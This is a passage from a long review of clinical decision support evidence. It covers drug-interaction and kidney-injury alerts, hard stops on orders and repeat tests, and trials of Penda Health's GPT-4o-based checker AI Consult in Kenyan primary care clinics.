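Many of them also compared computerised ordering with paper. An order entry system makes every prescription legible and can require a dose and a route, which prevents errors without any alerts. These studies therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the checks.

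Only one of the reviews that AHRQ examined limited its pooled analyses to randomised trials and studies that tracked results at many points before and after a change. It rated the evidence on adverse drug events as very low and the evidence on medication errors as moderate. But the comparison with paper for medication errors was based on two studies, with an odds ratio of 0.74 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.79. That interval runs from a reduction of about two-thirds in the odds of an error to an increase of more than three-quarters, so "moderate" seems generous. The evidence was firmer that improved decision support causes fewer errors than the standard kind (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.74 to 0.97).

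AHRQ also found that estimates of the alerts' benefits came from different studies and places than estimates of their unintended effects, such as alert fatigue. This made it hard to work out the alerts' net benefit in any one hospital.

### Alerts for kidney injury

Studies of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in kidney function, had results that differed by study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten non-randomised studies of these alerts, seven of which reported better outcomes, such as fewer deaths or shorter stays. Three randomised trials had less favourable results, and two of them found signs of harm in some groups of patients.

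*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the trials that found possible harm. The researchers had good reason to expect an alert to help, because kidney injury affects about 15% of hospital patients and causes no symptoms at first, and clinicians document fewer than half of the cases. They randomized 6,030 patients with kidney injury at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of them, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician's assistant opened the record. It linked to a set of relevant tests but did not name any drug to stop. For the other half, the software logged the alerts without displaying them.

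The alert had small effects on care. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the other group, and urine tests for 17.0% and 14.9%. Over the next 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the other group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), which makes a reduction of more than about 7% unlikely. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a reduction of 20%.

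#### More deaths in two hospitals

The results differed between hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the comparison group (8.6%). The risk of death was still higher in the alert group after adjusting for how ill the patients were, although the relative risk fell from 1.82 to 1.58. The death rate for such patients in these hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low.

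It is still unclear whether the alert caused any deaths. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. They could not explain the deaths by extra fluids, changes in drugs, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. The overall death rate was 8.9% both with and without alerts, so the higher rate with alerts in non-teaching hospitals was offset by a lower one in the four teaching hospitals (7.9% with alerts and 9.0% without). That doesn't prove the alert saved lives in the teaching hospitals, since chance could easily explain the difference. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger difference in the non-teaching hospitals, but grouping hospitals after seeing the results makes a striking difference easier to find.

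Wilson and colleagues suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important problems or pushed them to do something unnecessary. Larger hospitals may also have had other safeguards against mistakes such as wrong doses. Ethics boards had let the trial go ahead without patients' consent partly because an alert seemed harmless. Wilson and colleagues write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", although they also describe the finding as a hypothesis.

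#### More specific advice

The alert in that trial gave clinicians little to act on, so the same research group made its next ones more specific. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested pop-ups about three groups of drugs that may harm injured kidneys: NSAIDs, some blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues) tested advice tailored to each patient. A doctor and a pharmacist wrote recommendations for every patient in the trial within an hour of the software detecting kidney injury. The researchers then randomly chose which patients' clinicians received them.

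| Trial | What clinicians received | Change in care, with and without it | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2021 | A pop-up about the kidney injury | Documented the injury: 70.0% and 63.0% | 21.3% and 20.9% |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2023 | A pop-up about drugs to stop | Stopped such a drug within a day: 61.1% and 55.9% | 23.1% and 25.3% |
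| Aklilu and colleagues, 2024 | A note with personal recommendations | Carried out recommendations within a day: 33.8% and 24.3% | 19.8% and 18.4% |

All three interventions changed what clinicians did, but none had a statistically significant effect on the combined outcome. In the 2023 trial, 27% of patients on proton pump inhibitors had a bad outcome with the alert, compared with 31% without it. But the researchers estimated that stopping the drug explained only about 11% of that difference. The rest may have come from other changes in care, or the whole difference may have been due to chance.

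A talk about the 2021 trial, summarised by the clinical research methods website Rethinking Clinical Trials, lists four situations in which an alert can't work: the clinician already knows about the problem, doesn't care about it, has no specific action to take, or takes an action that doesn't matter. Several of these apply here. In the 2023 trial, doctors stopped NSAIDs in 79% of patients without any alert, which left little room for improvement. In the trial by Aklilu and colleagues, clinicians who weren't sent the recommendations still carried out almost a quarter of them. Each patient had about 3.6 recommendations, so a rise of 9.5 percentage points in the share carried out meant about one extra action for every three patients. That may have been too little to change anyone's health, or the actions may not help much once the kidneys are injured.

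Earlier warning has not solved the problem so far. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning score to find 180 patients at risk of kidney injury before any had appeared in their creatinine results. They assigned half of the patients to an early visit from a kidney specialist. Creatinine rose no less in this group than in the other patients, and 42% of the group developed kidney injury, compared with 36% of the others. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Clinicians were also less likely to follow advice from these early consultations than from ordinary ones.

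Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 randomised and non-randomised studies and found no significant change in deaths (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Kidney injury worsened in slightly fewer patients with alerts, but this result differed between randomised and non-randomised studies. About 68 patients per 1,000 had dialysis with alerts, compared with 59 without. The extra dialysis might be a harm, or it might be needed treatment that patients would otherwise have missed.

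These trials can't establish the value of every check. A kidney injury alert warns of a condition with few proven treatments, but when a check catches a tenfold overdose, cancelling the order plainly protects the patient.

### Checks on tests and scans

Some checks on test orders are meant to prevent tests that would give the doctor no new information. These checks succeed if they reduce testing without harming patients, so a trial that finds no change in health may be a good result. In Kwan's review, decision support improved test ordering by 6.8 percentage points across 30 trials. That average doesn't separate ordering needed tests from avoiding unneeded ones.

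David Bates and colleagues tested an alert against duplicate laboratory tests in a randomised trial at a Boston teaching hospital, published in 1999. When a doctor ordered a test that seemed to repeat a recent one, the software displayed a reminder. Doctors cancelled 69% of these orders, and when they overrode a reminder, they seemed justified in 41% of cases. The laboratory performed 27% of the apparently redundant tests in the reminder group and 51% in the control group. The estimated saving was only about $35,000 a year in laboratory charges. Many redundant tests never went through the order entry system, and the software screened only about half of the orders that did.

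Alerts about scans had a smaller effect in a trial by Joseph Doyle and colleagues, *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (2019). They randomly assigned 3,511 clinicians at Aurora Health Care in Wisconsin to receive or not receive alerts about scans that were probably inappropriate. The alerts reduced orders for the targeted scans by 6%, but the total number of expensive scans did not change significantly.

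By then the United States had already decided, in a 2014 law, to make such checks compulsory under Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. Clinicians would have to consult appropriateness software before ordering advanced outpatient scans such as CT and MRI, and Medicare would refuse to pay for a scan without proof that they had done so. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a test period in 2020 but repeatedly postponed the penalties because it could not find a workable way to verify the consultations when it processed claims. In January 2024 it paused the programme and withdrew the regulations, before anyone could learn whether a national requirement would reduce unnecessary scans or make patients better off.

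### Orders that should come in pairs

A check can also suggest an order that the doctor has forgotten. Many treatments need a second order to make them safe, such as a blood test to monitor a drug. Marc Overhage and colleagues called these "corollary orders" and tested software that suggested them. Their six-month randomised trial, published in 1997, took place on a general medical ward in Indianapolis. When a doctor ordered one of 87 selected tests or treatments, the software suggested the orders that should accompany it, and the doctor could accept or reject each one.

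Doctors who saw the suggestions placed the recommended orders 46.3% of the time, compared with 21.9% for doctors who didn't. This 24-point gain is about four times the average in Kwan's review. Pharmacists also had to contact doctors in the suggestion group about a third less often. However, the main result concerns orders rather than patients' health. Doctors also declined more than half of the suggestions, and accepted some kinds much more readily than others.

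Later evidence on corollary orders is mixed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* examined their effect separately in four studies. Three before-and-after or time-series studies found better prescribing. The fourth, a randomised trial in long-term care that tested several types of alert, found no effect. The Indianapolis software may have had an advantage because doctors could place the missing order directly from the suggestion. In Kwan's review, systems that let clinicians carry out the advice on the spot had gains 4.4 points larger than those that didn't, although this again compares different trials.

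When the doctor of the woman on warfarin chose the antibiotic, such software would immediately offer to order an INR test for three days later. Slight and colleagues found that clinicians who promise to monitor a patient often don't order the test. If her doctor accepted the suggestion, the laboratory would have the order, and the doctor wouldn't have to remember to place it later.

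## How forcefully should a check interrupt?

The Indianapolis software let doctors decline any order it suggested. A hospital can also make a warning hard to refuse. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with the two drugs in the woman's case, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

### A nearly hard stop on two drugs

Their randomised trial began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006, and the results appeared in 2010. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to an alert group or a control group. When a clinician in the alert group ordered both drugs together, or ordered one for a patient already on the other, a window appeared with a message that the software could not process the order. The clinician could get past it by recording that the antibiotic was meant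 to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, or by phoning a pharmacist. Penn Medicine, which runs both hospitals, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the order could still go through, but only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

Clinicians in the control group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, a phone call from a pharmacist when a patient had orders for both drugs. The trial therefore compared the block with another check rather than with no check.

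The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the alert group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). The difference of 44 percentage points is far larger than the average effect of decision support in Kwan's review.

But four patients in the alert group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought the prescribers had probably been distracted partway through and never made the call. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months, a few weeks early.

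The same board had first objected to the trial because it considered the block so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group seemed unethical. It agreed only on condition that the researchers watch for harm. MedPath's *Randomized controlled study trimethoprim sulfamethoxazole warfarin* reproduces the trial's registry entry, which lists late antibiotics and accidental interruption of warfarin among the outcomes.

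In an editorial, David Bates, who had run the Boston trial on duplicate laboratory tests, called the late antibiotics especially worrying because he thought waiting put those patients at greater risk than the interaction would have. The quick exception covered only the prevention of pneumocystis pneumonia, so a doctor treating a patient who already had it would apparently have had to phone.

The ten-minute measure also overstates the block's benefit. A doctor who meant to phone but forgot would count as a desired response, so the 111 successes may include some of the delayed patients. In the control group, a cancellation made after a pharmacist phoned at 20 minutes would have come too late to count. The difference in how many patients ended up taking both drugs was probably smaller than 44 points.

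Clinicians heeded the block about four times as often as the usual check. By the threshold calculation for warnings, the block is an improvement only if the average harm from stopping a safe order rises less than fourfold. A three-day wait for an urgent antibiotic is far worse than having to close an alert window, so a few such delays are enough to cancel the gain.

### Requiring an answer

In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) also tested a milder alert, for warfarin prescribed with NSAIDs. They assigned 1,963 clinicians to see either the software vendor's passive prompt or an alert that required an answer but still let them proceed.

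Requiring a response made no measurable difference. Clinicians refrained from reordering the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive prompts (154 of 560). The adjusted odds ratio for an inappropriate order when a response was required was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit or a considerable harm. The one study in Van de Velde's main analysis of required responses also found almost no effect.

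The two trials suggest that the phone call, more than the interruption, changed what clinicians did in the first trial. A clinician can close a window in a second, but phoning a pharmacist takes minutes and means defending the order to someone who knows the drugs. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the trials differed in their drugs and control groups.

### A prompt that doctors can ignore

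If an alert that demands an answer works no better than a passive prompt, the prompt is preferable because it doesn't interrupt anyone. Until recently, there was little good evidence that passive prompts have any effect. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that all the studies of passive alerts it included had positive results, but none was a randomised trial.

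The Indian experiment by Shao and colleagues helps fill that gap. It took place on HealthPlix, India's largest electronic record system for doctors, and involved 1,701 doctors who worked alone in their clinics. The company randomly chose 473 to see the prompts from 30 June 2022, while the other 1,228 used the software as before. After a month, all the doctors got the prompts. Including three months of earlier records, the analysis covers 2.81 million prescriptions.

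When a doctor entered two drugs with a major interaction, the first turned light red and a warning sign appeared beside the second. A line at the bottom of the screen named the two ingredients. The doctor could change the prescription or print it unchanged. After a pilot, the company added a note telling doctors that the warnings would not appear on the patient's copy, so that doctors would not change prescriptions merely to avoid embarrassment.

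Before the experiment, doctors in the prompt group wrote an average of 2.16 flagged pairs a day. The prompts reduced this by 0.186, or 8.6%, relative to the control group, which is one fewer flagged pair per doctor every five or six working days. The effect was about as large in the last week as in the first, and doctors spent no more time on each prescription. They also prescribed as many drugs as before, so they seem to have replaced drugs rather than left them out.

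#### Correction or learning?

A prompt can reduce flagged drug pairs because the doctor removes a drug after seeing the warning, or because the doctor remembers earlier warnings and avoids the pair from the start. Learning would be more valuable, since it could also protect patients when the software is down. Shao and colleagues conclude that both effects occurred, but their evidence for learning is weaker than their evidence for the overall reduction.

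To isolate learning, they left out every prescription that a doctor in the prompt group had corrected, then compared the rest with all the prescriptions in the control group. That comparison can show learning where there is none. Suppose each group drafts ten prescriptions with one flagged pair in each. A doctor in the prompt group corrects one because of the prompt, and nobody learns anything. Without the corrected prescription, the prompt group has nine flagged pairs and the control group has ten, so the missing pair looks like learning.

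The reduction in uncorrected prescriptions became clear only after several days, which is some evidence that doctors were learning. But they may also have needed a few days to notice the prompts and start acting on them.

A better test is the number of prescriptions that never contained a flagged pair, which corrections alone can't increase. This number rose by 0.49 a day in the prompt group relative to the control group. But the total number of prescriptions also rose, by 0.48 a day, so the number that contained a flagged pair at some point, corrected or not, hardly changed. Both estimates are imprecise, so some learning may have occurred, but immediate correction could explain most of the 8.6%.

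#### From flagged pairs to lives saved

The experiment counted drug pairs on the company's list of major interactions. Nobody read charts to judge whether each pair was a mistake. One of the paper's examples is spironolactone with telmisartan, two drugs that can raise potassium. Doctors sometimes combine these kinds of drugs on purpose to treat heart failure and monitor the patient's potassium. If the prompt led a doctor to give up such a combination, the change would count as an improvement.

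The only measure close to patients' health was how many returned within seven days, and that did not change significantly. The paper's estimates of 134 lives and $4.8 million saved per year are extrapolations. The estimate of lives saved multiplies India's population (1,307 million) by the share of people admitted to hospital each year (3.7%), the share of admissions attributed to interactions (1%), the 8.6% reduction in flagged pairs and a death rate of 0.32%. This assumes that every doctor in India would respond as these did, and that admissions for interactions would fall by the same percentage as flagged pairs. The experiment tested neither assumption. One of the three authors, Arnab Majumdar, works for HealthPlix, which has since made the prompts a permanent feature.

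### Blocks on repeat tests

Hard stops have a better record with laboratory tests. Powers and colleagues reviewed hard stops of all kinds and call them increasingly common but potentially problematic. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hospitals should involve users in the design and look carefully for harm. In one study they reviewed, the researchers said clinicians accepted the hard stops because the stops seldom appeared.

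Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group in Ohio, has blocked repeat tests since 2011. It first tried a pop-up for tests ordered twice on the same day, but doctors ignored it, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests*. The hospital then asked its medical staff to vet a list of a dozen tests and blocked same-day repeats of those. The doctors did not object to the list but insisted on a way around the block, so anyone who needs a repeat can phone the laboratory and explain why. The list, which covers only tests that no patient should need more than once in 24 hours, has grown to more than 1,200, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Test utilization improvements drive change for better patient care*.

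*Reducing duplicate testing* (2015) compared this block with an alert that doctors could bypass without giving a reason. The block stopped 92.3% of the repeat orders and the alert stopped 42.6%. The difference has since widened. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship Committee 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 14,952 blocks in 2024, and the laboratory went on to do the test in only 107 of those cases (0.7%). Cleveland Clinic's regional hospitals use alerts that doctors can bypass. These stopped only about 15% of repeats, and doctors there have been dismissing a growing share of the alerts. The alerts still prevented more tests in total than the blocks did (20,086), which implies they appeared roughly 134,000 times.

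The hospital calculates the number of tests prevented by subtracting the 107 overrides from the number of blocks, which probably overstates it. A doctor who tries the same order three times and gives up would count as three prevented tests. Repeated attempts were common at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, which blocked repeat tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, within 96 hours of a negative result. Healio's *EMR hard stop reduces repeat C. difficile testing* (2019) reports that 156 of the 293 blocks stopped a clinician who had already been blocked that day for the same patient. If Cleveland's doctors behaved similarly, the true number of prevented tests would be about 7,000 rather than 14,845. The hospital's count would also include repeat tests that were needed but that the doctor had no time to phone about.

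The number of tests that the laboratory actually performs is a better measure. At Barnes-Jewish it fell from 9.12 to 6.94 per 100 admissions after the block began. A larger study followed 15 US hospitals that tried to reduce *C. difficile* testing. The software at 13 of them responded to repeat orders, or to orders for patients who had recently taken a laxative, which could explain the diarrhoea. ACP Gastroenterology (2022) gives the rates before and after, and the last column shows the reduction after statistical adjustment:

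| Approach | Hospitals | Tests per 1,000 patient-days, before and after | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 9 | 13.1 and 9.9 | 33% |
| Soft stop | 4 | 10.5 and 7.6 | 23% |
| Staff intervention outside the record system | 2 | 12.6 and 9.9 | 21% |

Before adjustment, testing fell slightly more at the soft-stop hospitals (28%) than at the hard-stop hospitals (24%). The hard stop's advantage therefore depends on the adjustment, and the hospitals were not randomly assigned to their approaches. Soft stops seem to have worked much better here than at Cleveland's regional hospitals, possibly because some of these alerts told doctors something they might not know, such as when the patient last took a laxative.

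At Duke University, by contrast, restricting C. difficile tests reduced testing more than alerts that only discouraged it, according to Healio's *Test restrictions more effective than EHR-based support at reducing C. difficile testing* (2021). One of Duke's aims was to lower its publicly reported infection rate. Fewer tests can lower that rate even if just as many patients are infected, so the rate is a poor measure of whether the restriction is safe.

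### When to block an order

Blocking an order is easiest to justify when harm is nearly certain, legitimate exceptions are few, the patient has a safe alternative, and clinicians can get an exception quickly. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole does not fully meet any of these conditions, which helps explain why the trial ended as it did.

Strom's example of an order that justifies a hard stop is isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. He also called the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic one of the very few shown to matter, but a doctor can usually manage that danger with a lower warfarin dose and extra INR tests, whereas no one can undo a birth defect. Blocking same-day repeat tests still seems reasonable even though the tests do little harm, because they are almost always useless and a mistaken block usually does little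 harm too. The more harm a mistaken block could do, the more certain the hospital needs to be that the order is wrong.

**Few legitimate exceptions.** Clinicians overrode only 0.7% of the blocks in Cleveland, but clinicians in the Philadelphia trial reordered the drug within ten minutes after 43% of blocks. Even if only a quarter of those reorders were justified, more than one block in ten would have stopped an appropriate order. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 of its patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who have HIV. Before introducing a block, a hospital could estimate how often it would stop an appropriate order by reviewing the charts of patients whose doctors overrode a softer alert.

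**A safe alternative.** Cephalexin can often replace the antibiotic for a urinary infection but not for pneumocystis pneumonia. A block on prescribing the antibiotic with warfarin would therefore need to distinguish between the two infections, and the order alone may not show which one the patient has. Cleveland's block shows the earlier test result, which is usually all the doctor needs. Warfarin with an NSAID may be a better pair to block, since many patients can take acetaminophen for pain, but for that pair Strom's team tested only an alert that clinicians could answer and ignore.

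Doctors in both Philadelphia and Cleveland had to phone to get a fast exception to a blocked order. If a doctor in Cleveland forgets to phone, the patient usually misses only a redundant blood test, but a patient in Philadelphia could go without treatment for days. Some hospitals can't offer even a phone call. Slides from ARUP Laboratories list the lack of any workaround system as one reason Cleveland's regional hospitals got alerts that doctors could bypass.

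Treatment can also lapse when software stops a drug and someone has to restart it. *"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) studied Australian hospitals where antibiotic orders end after five days unless the prescriber changes the setting or renews them. Among 34 patients whose orders ended this way, one missed 24 hours of treatment by accident and another missed 48. Neither had any recorded harm. Contributing factors included thin weekend staffing and a computer failure that forced the ward to return to paper charts.

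Strom suggested that a simpler process might have prevented some of the delays in Philadelphia. The software could, for example, send each blocked order straight to a pharmacist, who would have to release it or phone the doctor within a set time. A distracted doctor could then forget the order without leaving the patient untreated, as long as a pharmacist was on duty.

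## Can a language model usefully check a clinician's plan?

The block in Philadelphia compared two drug names, so it could not tell a urinary infection from pneumocystis pneumonia. A language model that reads the clinician's notes might be able to. Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested such a model on thousands of patients. Its checker, AI Consult, reviews the whole visit, from the patient's history to the prescription.

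Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, a health worker with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the work of one officer, Vyonne Njeri, whose team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. When a four-month-old boy came in with what looked like a cold, AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate and suggested she check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

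### How AI Consult works

The first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used it. In 115 of them (7.8%), the model gave potentially harmful advice, most often an unsuitable drug. Some of its mistakes came from a lack of local context. It interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although oxygen levels are normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

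In 62% of visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up at least partly in their final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result. An earlier audit by Penda had found nothing unsafe in 100 outputs. If the true rate of unsafe outputs was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 was about one in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

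Clinicians pressed the button in fewer than half of consultations. In January 2025 Penda therefore switched to a version that runs by itself, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe in detail:

1. The clinician fills in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs) and moves on to another.
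2. The record system sends everything typed so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It adds a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good and bad entries.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.
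5. The clinician changes the plan or leaves it as it is. After a change, the model reviews the record again.

Yellow is therefore a passive prompt and red an interruptive alert, and neither can block an order. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The model flagged that the diagnosis did not explain the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the diagnosis. A rule that checks drug orders would not catch this error of omission.

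Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

Penda sets the threshold for each colour by changing the model's instructions and examples. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because a clinician needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. The model gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Penda considered many of these reasonable but relaxed the standard, because meeting it would have required clinicians to change their note-writing too much. It also stopped the model from asking for tests the clinics don't have, or for blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. In early testing, acknowledging one red alert set off a review of the section the clinician was still writing, which could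 produce another red alert and repeat the cycle.

### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. The difference looks like a slip, because OpenAI gives the size of one group as 20,859 and the paper gives 20,589. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

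The main results cover the period from March onwards. The paper reports the relative reductions and how many visits it took to avoid one error, which together imply these approximate error rates:

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
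| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

AI Consult prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, compared with 0.79 or more in the studies of overridden alerts. Random disagreement tends to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes by the end of the study (about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others). Suppose a clinician tells a mother to come back if the fever lasts but doesn't write it down. The raters would count the missing follow-up plan as an error, and a reminder from AI Consult would remove that error without changing the child's care.

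#### Coaching and red alerts

The tool had little effect on treatment at first, reducing treatment errors by 4.3% in the opening month (95% confidence interval from a 3.0% increase to an 11.1% reduction). The model ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red verdict. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups did, which means the clinicians with access were mostly not acting on the alerts.

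Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool. It showed them all how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues', and it praised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% in this group and stayed at about 40% in the group without the tool. The share of visits in which the model's first verdict was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that were less likely to trigger a red alert.

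The colours were useful for identifying treatment errors but not test errors. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended red for treatment, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green, so even a green plan could contain an error. For tests, the error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

#### How the patients fared

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached about 38% of them. In the group with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients went elsewhere for care was an even poorer guide to the quality of care. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to go elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

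Staff filed 12 safety reports, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool. The model, running silently in the background, had issued several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs. The other patient who died was an infant with low blood oxygen, whose clinician had access to the tool. The model had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably in the early weeks, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

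OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

### The randomised trial

A few days after that study ended, a team including three of its researchers began a trial that measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had read the model's advice about one patient could apply it to the next. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in running the trial or analysing its results.

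The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event.

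Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the tool. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helps patients, though its results make a large harm unlikely.

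#### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The group without the tool did slightly better in the raw figures, but the group with it did better in the adjusted figure. This can happen when the groups contain different mixes of patients. Random assignment evens out such differences when there are many units, but the trial assigned only 103 officers, who worked at different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

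Imagine just two clinics, with failures much more common at Clinic A:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 60 of 1,500 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 35 of 3,500 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

In these invented figures, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics, but its overall failure rate is higher because most of its patients come from Clinic A. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients at the same clinic. The trial's statistical model also allowed for differences between officers, so a few officers with unusually many failures would affect the adjusted result less than the raw one.

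Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so the uneven mix of clinics is only a likely cause. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves some caution. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. Each group had only about 100 failures, so the missing patients' outcomes could change the estimate noticeably.

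#### Notes, plans and red alerts

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the completeness of the notes (1.68) and the treatment plan (1.71). Unlike in the earlier study, visits took about as long with the tool as without it (median 11 minutes in both groups).

The physicians then examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. An alert can give safe advice about a plan that was already fine, so these figures don't measure precision, the share of red alerts that flagged a real problem. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how many dangerous plans received a green tick.

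Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day. If 35–45% of them triggered one red alert each, as in the 2025 study, and 4.2% of those alerts gave unsafe or inappropriate advice, officers would have to recognise bad advice in about 15 to 19 visits a day.

Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Most of these 716 unjustified responses, at least 484, came from officers who had followed the advice at least in part, since officers rejected it in only 232 cases. The panel apparently thought the officers should usually have done more. Reviewers of older drug alerts, by contrast, often sided with the clinician.

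### Better plans, but no clear benefit to patients

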